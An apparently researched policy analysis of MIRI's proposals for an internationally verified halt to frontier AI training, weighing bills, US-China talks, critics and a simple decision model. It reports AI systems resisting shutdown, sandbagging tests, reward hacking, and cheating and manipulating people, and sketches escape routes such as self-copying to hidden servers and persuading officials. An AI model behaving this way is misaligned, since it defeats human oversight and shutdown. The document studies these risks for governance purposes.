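
| | UK bill | US bill | Team's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP |
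| What happens to other advanced AI | The government monitors and restricts precursors | Development pauses until a regulator has rules | People keep using existing models, and smaller runs may need approval |
| International part | Britain leads a coalition for a worldwide ban | The United States seeks agreements with other countries | The United States and China enforce the halt together |

Both bills define the forbidden system by what it can do, which the team avoided because abilities are hard to predict and test. The American definition has a further problem, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also covers AI that merely matches human performance and AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI's president said that the company's new model, Astra, might already qualify as artificial general intelligence.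 If Congress passed the definition unchanged, regulators and OpenAI might start by arguing over whether Astra was legal.

The bills are strong evidence that some legislators want a ban, though they only weakly suggest that the idea came from MIRI. A Turkish report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, says that ControlAI drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, and that neither is likely to pass. The Los Angeles Times also calls the American bill unlikely to pass, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it.

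Mynet describes a third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which Republicans and Democrats sponsored together in July. It would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their own systems. Despite the similar name, it would do far less than the team's Off Switch, because a company could comply and still train larger models every year.

### Pacing and the White House

On 12 September, four days after Sobel introduced his bill, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. By MIRI's count, more than a thousand AI company employees have also called for a possible slowdown.

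Miotti responded that slowing down "would do nothing" to reduce the risk of extinction. Whether he is right depends on how hard alignment is. A slower race could give researchers enough time if they need only another year or two, but if they need several generations, as MIRI believes, the race would still end before they solved it. Wiblin thinks companies must at least slow down while their models are around the human level, to leave time for testing them and checking the work the models do.

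Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an *Economist* article carried by the Hindustan Times. At the end of September he signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that he called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it.

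By October the heads of three leading AI companies were asking for more restraint than the president would accept. This helps MIRI, because a politician can no longer dismiss the danger as something only outsiders believe in. It may also make MIRI's task harder, because an official who wants to respond to the warnings can now support pacing, which the industry likes, and feel that this is enough.

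### The new Congress

Democrats won November's congressional elections by a wide margin. Wiblin gives them at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' anger. He cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

A safety bill could now plausibly get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, since only four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, that would require at least eleven Republican senators and as many as forty Republican representatives. Wiblin doesn't expect Congress to reach those numbers for any rule strict enough to be very useful. The Sanders-Casar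 bill's sponsors would also have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when the old Congress ends in January.

Wiblin expects Congress to try smaller measures first. It could require companies to protect their models from theft, strengthen export controls on chips, or add money for government testing to a spending bill that a president can't easily veto. It could also make companies' staff answer questions under oath, such as which models they are training and how much compute they are using. Several of these measures would help a government that later wanted to order a halt, but legislators can support them without wanting a halt themselves, for example if they favor stricter chip controls simply to beat China.

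### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took the task seriously and the Chinese "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". He thinks more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China's leaders talk about them more openly. But he can also imagine Beijing letting the Americans agonise over safety while Chinese companies sell their models around the world.

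Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in May 2026 to restart the talks. Shortly before the meeting, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, three American policy researchers from outside MIRI, went to China to argue to experts there that both countries should worry about losing control of AI, which is MIRI's central concern. They went as researchers, not as negotiators. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) called loss of control "one of the most consequential risks of our time".

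The mood had worsened by September. American agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models. Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy to hold China back, a reading that had some basis, since he also wanted to block sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Altman suggested that Trump and Xi could share a Nobel Peace Prize for a one-page agreement. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles, and told *The Economist* that a concrete agreement might need "some accident or crisis".

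The summit produced slightly more than that. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In its statement, China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government promised to limit what it builds. In early November, Lonergan (2026) still considered the usefulness of the whole exercise an open question in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*.

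A channel for reporting incidents resembles an early step on MIRI's gradual path to a halt, but governments can stay at that stage indefinitely. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process that will take at least one to two years and won't end in a single arms control treaty. One reason is that China has no clearly empowered body for judging the risks of frontier AI, and the American body is voluntary and contested. The joint inspections in the team's draft would need a competent agency on each side.

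### Why the sceptics expect no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI risk. They take loss of control seriously and want an agreement with China, but after interviewing leading arms control negotiators they concluded that a treaty won't happen if things continue as they are. On Shapira's podcast, Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification takes two-thirds of the senators present. He had been more open to the idea in July, when he said that a treaty with China might have to be on the table, according to NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*.

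The brothers instead expect an emergency deal. They think a rogue AI will eventually kill a great many people, perhaps by cutting off power to much of the country for a month, and that Trump will then negotiate directly with Xi. Such a deal could bypass the Senate, but a later president could abandon it much more easily than a treaty, so it would be a poor basis for a halt that might have to last for decades.

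Harris's second objection is that after such a disaster, an American president would have to be sure that China had stopped, and the technology for checking that doesn't exist yet. He wants the government to prepare enforcement tools in advance. So the brothers reject the team's treaty as politically impossible but still want much of the equipment it would need.

Other sceptics reject the goal as well. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that China wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In its view, American companies would mostly obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own people didn't obey. The institute compares this with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

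That is a serious objection to an agreement under which each country polices itself. The team's draft would avoid relying on Chinese courts by putting American inspectors in Chinese data centres, but those inspectors would have to be good enough to find secret projects. People who think cheating is certain will want proof that the inspectors can do this before they sign anything, and the team can't yet offer it.

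The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* accepts talks between the two governments but opposes enforceable limits, which it argues would let other countries catch up. It warns that the Washington Naval Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks, while Barnett and Scher cite both agreements as helpful precedents. R Street and MIRI disagree partly because R Street regards a lead in AI as a source of prosperity and security, whereas MIRI thinks the winner of a race to superintelligence would die with everyone else.

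Some people who favour cooperation want to keep it modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends an exchange of technical advice that involves no negotiation. The Center for American Progress wanted the September talks to deal with loss of control, but told readers not to expect a treaty.

### MIRI's memo on China

MIRI has collected quotations to answer the claim that China would never cooperate. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026, updated 13 October) includes quotations going back to 2017. In July 2026, for example, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control. In 2023, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

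The most specific evidence in the memo is a September 2026 document from the committee that sets China's AI standards. It warns that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can anticipate, and discusses reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately underperformed in tests. These concerns are close to MIRI's own, and they appear in guidance for Chinese developers, which would do little to impress foreigners.

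The memo is good evidence that Chinese leaders at least sometimes think about losing control of AI, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to a halt. None of the official statements includes an offer to stop training large models or to admit foreign inspectors, and a government can want AI to stay under human control while building as much of it as possible. MIRI also chose the quotations to show a willingness to coordinate, so readers can't judge from them how typical they are.

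More quotations wouldn't persuade the National Institute for Public Policy either, because it already believes that China wants an agreement and finds that suspicious. Both sides would have better evidence if China made a concession that a government planning to cheat would prefer to avoid, such as letting American inspectors count the chips in even one large data centre.

### Waiting for something worse

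Jiang, the Harris brothers and Wiblin all think governments may not act decisively until something worse happens. The team published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* on 4 August 2026, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. MIRI describes it as a framework for predicting whether a warning shot, an alarming event that people survive, will lead to an effective response, and the team applied it to several possible events.

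The July attack led to bills, a letter from parliamentarians, calls for pacing, an accord and a new dialogue, all within about ten weeks. But none of these had put a binding limit on the training of AI models by the time of the American elections. Because the team's standard requires an effective response, the attack was at best a partial success as a warning.

Wiblin thinks politicians could be 10 or 100 times more willing to act after the next shock, and he wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think. He expects the debate to become less expert, because many legislators involved will know little about AI and the public will be angry enough to welcome interference with AI companies. He guesses that better-informed groups will rally around "ban superintelligence" because it is simple and easy to explain.

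A slogan could win votes for a law that nobody knows how to enforce. Somebody would still have to decide which training runs to stop, find the chips and check that China was doing the same. It would help that the team had worked out these details before anyone in power wanted them. But while Congress could pass a ban within a week of a shock, tamper-resistant controls for chips would take years to develop, so preparing documents is not enough unless governments also start on the equipment.

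This plan also assumes there will be another warning. If dangerous systems hide the danger as well as MIRI expects, the political moment that Wiblin and the Harris brothers are preparing for may never come.

### Whether governments use the designs

Public information about the events of 2026 is much stronger evidence that politicians have become frightened than that anyone in government has used the team's research. An invitation or a bill doesn't show such use. A citation in a law or a hearing would be better evidence, and the best would be that an official had tested one of the team's verification methods or taken its draft into a negotiation.

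The designs have drawn some interest from researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, has published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and at least one other proposal, eva b's plan for middle powers, borrows verification rules like MIRI's. Other groups want the same kind of verification technology but don't necessarily want a halt. *We Need AI Treaties*, from the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, argues that rivals can't agree on limits until somebody builds the tools to check them.

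Even ControlAI, whose goal is nearly the same as MIRI's, proposes a different arrangement. ControlAI's Miotti wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and use the West's hold over the chip supply to deter everyone else. He rules out a global regulator, whereas the team's draft relies on an international body and gives China a veto. Congress would probably accept ControlAI's version more readily, but the Chinese government would be harder to persuade, because it already suspects that Americans talk about safety as a way to deny it chips.

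### Did the demand for a halt close doors?

MIRI (2024) observed in its communications strategy that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, but it chose to ask for a complete shutdown anyway.

MIRI took part in the Senate forum in 2023 despite its pessimism. This is weak evidence of how policymakers would receive a demand for a halt, since Bourgon's immediate requests were much milder than the team's later draft. The Harris brothers had a similar experience when they began talking to US officials in 2020. By their account, people at Open Philanthropy, then almost the only funder of AI safety work, had told them not to, fearing that the government would hear how powerful AI might become, ignore the risk and start a crash programme to build it. The officials they met thought the warning sounded far-fetched but were willing to worry if AI kept improving.

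The brothers do think some things are better left unsaid, and Jeremie Harris named this as a disagreement with Yudkowsky when Shapira asked whether the United States should get bombs ready in case data centres went rogue. The team's draft allows airstrikes as a last resort, so an official who might consider a halt could be reluctant to be seen with it.

The team probably lost little support among its firmest opponents by asking for so much. R Street rejects any enforceable limit on American AI, so it would also have opposed a treaty that merely capped training at ten times today's level. The team more likely lost support among people in the middle, such as officials who would welcome help with counting chips or checking test results but don't want to endorse a halt to get it. It matters to them that they can read the team's verification studies separately from its treaty. The longest study,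 from 2024, barely mentions a halt.

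## Does the work keep its value if alignment is easier than MIRI thinks?

An official can want help counting chips without endorsing a halt, because building the capacity to stop AI development is a separate decision from making a halt the top priority. The decision to build that capacity depends much less on how hard you think alignment is. Governments can use chip records and trained inspectors for many purposes, whereas a moratorium lasting decades makes sense mainly as protection against losing control of AI.

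### An Off Switch for people who disagree with MIRI

Barnett and Scher write in MIRI's agenda that it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop AI development together if it decides to. They point out that building an Off Switch doesn't commit anyone to using it, and that people can build one without agreeing on the size of the danger. They also expect its monitoring and enforcement to help against terrorism, the spread of dangerous abilities and unauthorised use of AI.

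That argument is more convincing for some parts of an Off Switch than for others. MIRI's agenda distinguishes the ability to deal with an emergency, such as a rogue AI system, from the ability to maintain a moratorium for years. Barnett and Scher say many people already support the emergency measures, but that these aren't enough and the long-term capacity is the key to success.

Someone who expects alignment to go fairly well still has good reasons to want a list of large data centres, strong protection against theft and a rehearsed way to shut down a rogue system, but little reason to want a law against publishing better training methods. The team's draft agreement needs such a law because better methods would make limits on chips useless over ten or twenty years, which doesn't matter in an emergency that lasts a few weeks. So the less intrusive part of the Off Switch has the widest appeal,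 and the part the team cares about most depends much more on pessimism about alignment.

An Off Switch that governments build now and use only if something goes wrong might even be worth more to an optimist than to MIRI. To use invented numbers, suppose an optimist thinks there is a 30% chance that AI development is heading for disaster, that a clear warning would come in time in half of those cases, and that an Off Switch would then prevent the disaster half the time. The Off Switch adds 7.5 percentage points to the optimist's estimated chance of a good outcome. A pessimist who thinks disaster is 95% likely but expects a useful warning only one time in ten gets 4.75 points from the same Off Switch. An Off Switch is worth most to people who expect to notice when they should use it, and MIRI doesn't expect anyone to have that chance with the most dangerous systems.

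### The team's own list of disagreements

Barnett and Scher end MIRI's agenda with an appendix of assumptions that readers may reject. They say their plans would change if these turned out to be substantially wrong. The difficulty of alignment is one of the appendix's twelve headings, but they call the feasibility of a halt the most important.

The first column of the table gives six of their assumptions. The other two work out what would follow if each were false.

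| Assumption | If it is false, is an Off Switch still useful? | If it is false, should governments still seek a halt first? |
|---|---|---|
| Enough countries can agree to a long halt | Yes, within one country or a few | No |
| Governments can enforce a halt | Only the parts that work | No |
| Alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes, against misuse and to check other agreements | Probably not |
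| Dangerous systems will arrive within years or decades | Yes, but there is less hurry | Not yet |
| Defences will often fail against weapons made with AI | Yes, mainly against loss of control | Yes, if alignment is hard |
| A race to superintelligence has no winner, because the AI would probably be misaligned | Yes | Less clearly, since somebody might gain by winning |

Barnett and Scher say they chose their focus by considering how likely each scenario was and how much their work on it could reduce the risk of catastrophe. They don't expect work on strategies other than a halt to reduce that risk much. An optimist about alignment would probably reject this assumption first. If alignment is only moderately hard, a better safety plan for a company or a US National Project could save a great many lives, and researchers who work on a halt can't spend that time writing one.

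Some of the other assumptions become more worrying if alignment is easy. Barnett and Scher think that the United States might try to use advanced AI to dominate other countries, and that China might threaten war if it found out. With easy alignment, the winner of the race gets an obedient superintelligence, so its rivals have more reason to be afraid. Countries would want to know what was happening in each other's data centres even if nobody expected the AI to rebel.

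### Demand from the companies' own staff

If the team's claim is right, people who don't share MIRI's pessimism should want similar tools for their own reasons, and some do. Thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Most of the signatories presumably think AI development can go well, or they would have quit. The Harris brothers reject a treaty, but they told Shapira that the government should prepare ways to enforce an emergency deal.

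The employees asked for a slower pace, which could be harder to verify than a complete stop. Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that chips are switched off. To confirm that a rival is training models half as fast as it could, they would need to know what the chips are doing and how much progress that work produces. So research on inspecting busy data centres could be at least as useful for slowing AI development as for stopping it.

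Free Beacon itself expects such agreements to fail, as it thinks the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. It argues that most American allies didn't build nuclear weapons because the United States promised to defend them, and that the treaty mattered much less. That is a reason to doubt any international limit on AI, but a weaker objection to tools the United States could use alone, such as a registry of its own chips.

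### AI 2040's Plan A

AI Futures' *Plan A* (2026) is a much more developed alternative to MIRI's halt. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four colleagues wrote it as a story about how the world could avoid the ending of their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, in which a race to superintelligence led to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the new story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, a year before AI research would otherwise have been fully automated, and the world then delays superintelligence until 2040.

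The plan is a recommendation, and its authors don't expect events to go that way. They wrote it as a story because they think most policy proposals prove unworkable once somebody tries to describe in plausible detail how they would succeed.

AI Futures doesn't expect people to keep effective control of superintelligent AI if the race continues, and it says the industry has nothing close to an adequate plan. But it thinks a slower and more open approach could work. Under Plan A, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and all of them slowly make AI more capable until they reach superintelligence. The MIRI team's draft would forbid the large training runs that Plan A requires, and it sets no date for allowing them again.

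The two plans differ most sharply over research. AI Futures would make all AI research public so that every country could understand what was happening and help enforce the limits. The team would ban some of the same research and make it illegal to publish. Openness makes it harder for a participant to conceal an important discovery, but it also gives the discovery to countries outside the deal and lets secret projects manage with fewer chips. Sharing safety methods helps everyone if companies can find ones that mostly work, but if nobody can find any for a superintelligence, openness mainly spreads the means of building one.

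Both plans still depend on knowing where the chips are. Plan A's supplements include a verification plan, a paper on covert AI projects and another on security, all subjects the team has studied. A chip registry or network tap designed for MIRI's treaty would also be useful under Plan A, although inspectors would have to look for forbidden runs and also judge whether approved companies were advancing too fast. Plan A also relies on what it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". The name suggests that each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down, which would require knowing where they were.

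AI Futures wants a deal that would hold even if alignment were solved. Its reason is that if one company aligned its AI first, a tiny group or even a single person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and some of their options would amount to taking over the world. Scher and colleagues use nearly the same argument for a halt. The argument supports Plan A better than it supports a halt, because letting many other companies catch up is one way to stop a single company from getting too far ahead.

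Events may move too fast for either plan. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, in the issue *AI #194*, that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has AI rapidly accelerating its own development in 2027. A deal in 2029 would come two years after that. Mowshowitz agrees that the point of no return could come in 2027, but he thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much in response to a METR report on how quickly AI research is speeding up. If Kokotajlo is right, governments will have to work with inspectors and existing hardware, because chip controls that a capable state can't defeat would still be years away.

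### Paul Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano is much more worried than most optimists but much less certain than MIRI. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and now leads the Alignment Research Center. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke only for himself in three public lectures in November 2026.

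Christiano said that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even. He hoped the real chance was much lower because developers wouldn't go quite that fast, but he called the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also warned that any such figure is an opinion, because there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events to base it on.

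Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. But his definition also covers some futures in which humanity survives without being in charge, so his roughly 50% estimate of takeover isn't a 50% estimate of extinction, and the gap between him and MIRI is larger than the difference between their percentages.

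Christiano argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and will increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers punish the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't come to see people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely. He thinks much of the risk is more than a year away but sees a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He therefore thinks the world should probably slow AI development now, until it has the security and governance to slow it sharply when that matters most.

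None of this requires alignment to be nearly impossible. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial, and his argument needs only the claim that nobody can yet rely on them. Someone could agree, expect researchers to find better fixes within five years, and still want AI development slowed to give them that time. But a country that slows down early and alone may lose a lead it would need later, when systems are more dangerous and researchers would learn more from a pause.

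In his second lecture, Christiano argued that "just shut it down" is harder to do than it sounds. He also discussed the advantages he expects AI systems to have over people in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons. Any of these could undermine an emergency shutdown, for example if an AI copied itself to hidden servers or persuaded officials that nothing was wrong. This is a good reason to prepare the shutdown early, but it also weakens the idea that an Off Switch allows governments to wait, because the switch may stop working around the time they decide to use it.

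Christiano spent the third lecture on what to do, including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination. Someone who starts from roughly even odds can evidently arrive at many of the subjects the team works on.

### When is it worth seeking a halt?

A simple illustrative model, with made-up numbers, helps separate the effect of pessimism from the effect of political hope.

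Let p be the chance of a good outcome if there is no halt, and q the chance if there is one. Let h be the chance that an effort to get a halt succeeds. If the effort fails, it may have done some damage on the way, for example by driving careful people out of AI companies, so let c be the amount by which failure lowers p. Anyone who seeks a halt then has a chance of hq + (1 − h)(p − c) of a good outcome, compared with p for someone who doesn't. Seeking a halt is worthwhile when

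h(q − p) > c(1 − h).

The left side is the expected gain from success, and the right side is the expected damage from failure. The table shows the largest c, in percentage points, that three people could accept.

| | p | q | Largest acceptable c if h is 5% | Largest acceptable c if h is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 5% | 80% | 3.9 | All 5 |
| Someone in the middle | 50% | 85% | 1.8 | 8.8 |
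| Optimist | 70% | 90% | 1.1 | 5 |

If a halt is 5% likely, the pessimist can accept losing nearly four fifths of the small chance that things go well without one, while the optimist can accept losing only about one sixty-fourth of a much larger chance. Both would like a halt and agree on how likely it is, but the pessimist should be willing to take far greater risks to get it.

The difference is starker if you ask how likely a halt must be before it is worth putting all your effort into it. That threshold is p/q, which is about 6% for the pessimist and 78% for the optimist. A small increase in political hope can therefore lead a pessimist to work almost entirely on a halt. That resembles what happened at MIRI, which had long been pessimistic about alignment and more recently became hopeful about the politics.

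The model also shows why the capacity to halt is easier to justify than the effort to get a halt first. If the tools people build along the way help with misuse or pacing, a campaign for a halt leaves something useful even if it fails. If that benefit outweighs the damage, c is negative and the effort is worthwhile for all three people, however small h is.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats q as fixed, but critics of a pause doubt that q would be much higher than p. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so alignment might stagnate during a halt. It cites the years before GPT-3's launch in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and did mostly theory, with MIRI at the forefront. If a halt raised the pessimist's chance only from 5% to 20%, the largest acceptable c would fall from 3.9 points to 0.8.

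The comparison with the years before 2020 isn't quite fair to the team's proposal, because the draft would let researchers keep studying existing models, and they have far more to study now than they had then. But the harder alignment is, the less certain it is that even decades of study would solve it, so the pessimism that makes p low should also make q lower.

A halt could also last too long. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who researches AI risk, thinks it unlikely that people would stop AI and then not restart it for an extremely long time, because they would hardly forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The comparison is persuasive if you think the danger from AI is real. An optimist might instead compare the delay to keeping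 a patient off a promising drug, and the model leaves out the harm to people who die during the delay.

Success and failure don't cover all the possibilities either. Anton Leicht, a critic of pausing, expects a "second best" pause and thinks it would be worse than none, according to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, which disputes much of his case. He expects it to be unilateral and to lack important pieces such as export controls, because politicians wouldn't design it with extinction in mind. The model would have to count such a pause as a failure with a high c, even though the pause's supporters would celebrate it as a success.

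The numbers also affect each other. A government frightened enough to agree to a halt would probably also regulate companies better if there were no halt, so its fear would raise p as well as h. More aggressive campaigning might raise both h and c. The model also leaves out the risk that someone abuses the system for enforcing a halt.

### The quarrel over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, people who were all worried about AI argued over roughly these quantities. Scott Alexander had published "Against SURA" (short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a post attacking the view that careful AI companies should stop even if their rivals won't, that worried employees should quit whatever their role is, and that a country that takes the danger seriously should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

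Alexander calls any route to a global pause, including the AI Futures plan, Plan A, and everything else Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes Plan C as one in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up.

Mowshowitz quotes Alexander as putting the overall chance of doom at 25% and the success rate of a really good version of Plan C at 90% or more. Those figures largely explain Alexander's position. If p is 75%, q is 90% and h is 5%, the largest acceptable c is only 0.8 points. With numbers like these, damaging the careful companies for a small chance of a pause would be reckless. Turning an ordinary Plan C into a really good one would also be worth a lot, since it could raise the chance of survival about as much as a halt would.

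His critics reject different parts of the sum. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thinks p is far too high. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Habryka calls it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

Mowshowitz is unsure whether alignment is hopeless under Plan C, but he gives reasons why p could be very low even if it isn't. The companies might carry out a workable strategy badly, or they might solve alignment and still cause a disaster because nobody has a good plan for what to do with the resulting AI. A way to halt AI development would help in both cases, so easier alignment would not by itself make the team's work unnecessary.

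Mowshowitz also disputes c. He accepts that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the chance of survival lies in Plan C, and he calls this Alexander's strongest point. He agrees that the world should support a pause while preparing to do without one, but thinks it isn't obvious that each person or group should do both. He also thinks people who resign and speak out probably help both plans, by making the public and the companies take the danger more seriously. If he is right, c is negative for moderate versions of the campaign. He is less confident about the extreme versions, and agrees that they would damage Plan C if everybody followed them.

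Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, tries to reduce c by designing a better pause. A leading company would stop its frontier training, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the staff to alignment and products. It would resume training if no other company followed. Irving argues that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for such a pause. He also argues that promising to pause only if others do wouldn't necessarily be easier for a company, because it would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing.

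The option to resume limits the damage, but a company still loses the time it spends paused. A two-month pause would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of six to twelve months. There is some evidence that a company can tolerate a short pause. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to improve security, and still released Astra afterwards. But Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI had also written into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. A company can evidently pause for a few weeks, but that doesn't make it likely to stay paused until it knows whether its system is safe.

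Vitalik Buterin objects to Plan C for another reason. He thinks it amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalistic race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys build the dangerous technology faster. Whether his objection is fair depends on how much safety work the careful companies would do with their lead, which is what Alexander and Habryka disagree about most.

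The team's proposal differs because its draft has the United States and China stop together. Alexander made this distinction in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument in which a supporter keeps proposing that both countries pause and an opponent keeps complaining that China would race ahead. The supporter, like the team, would let people keep using existing chatbots, and admits that China might refuse or cheat. In a later reply to Buterin, quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves.

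So Alexander, who puts the chance of doom at 25%, wants roughly what the team wants. If an attempt to negotiate it failed, the careful companies would keep their lead, because neither country would have stopped. The attempt would use up some money, a few researchers' time and whatever goodwill the demand loses with officials. It would do more harm if people who accepted MIRI's case also resigned from the more careful companies, which is the kind of damage Alexander fears, but the draft agreement doesn't call for resignations.
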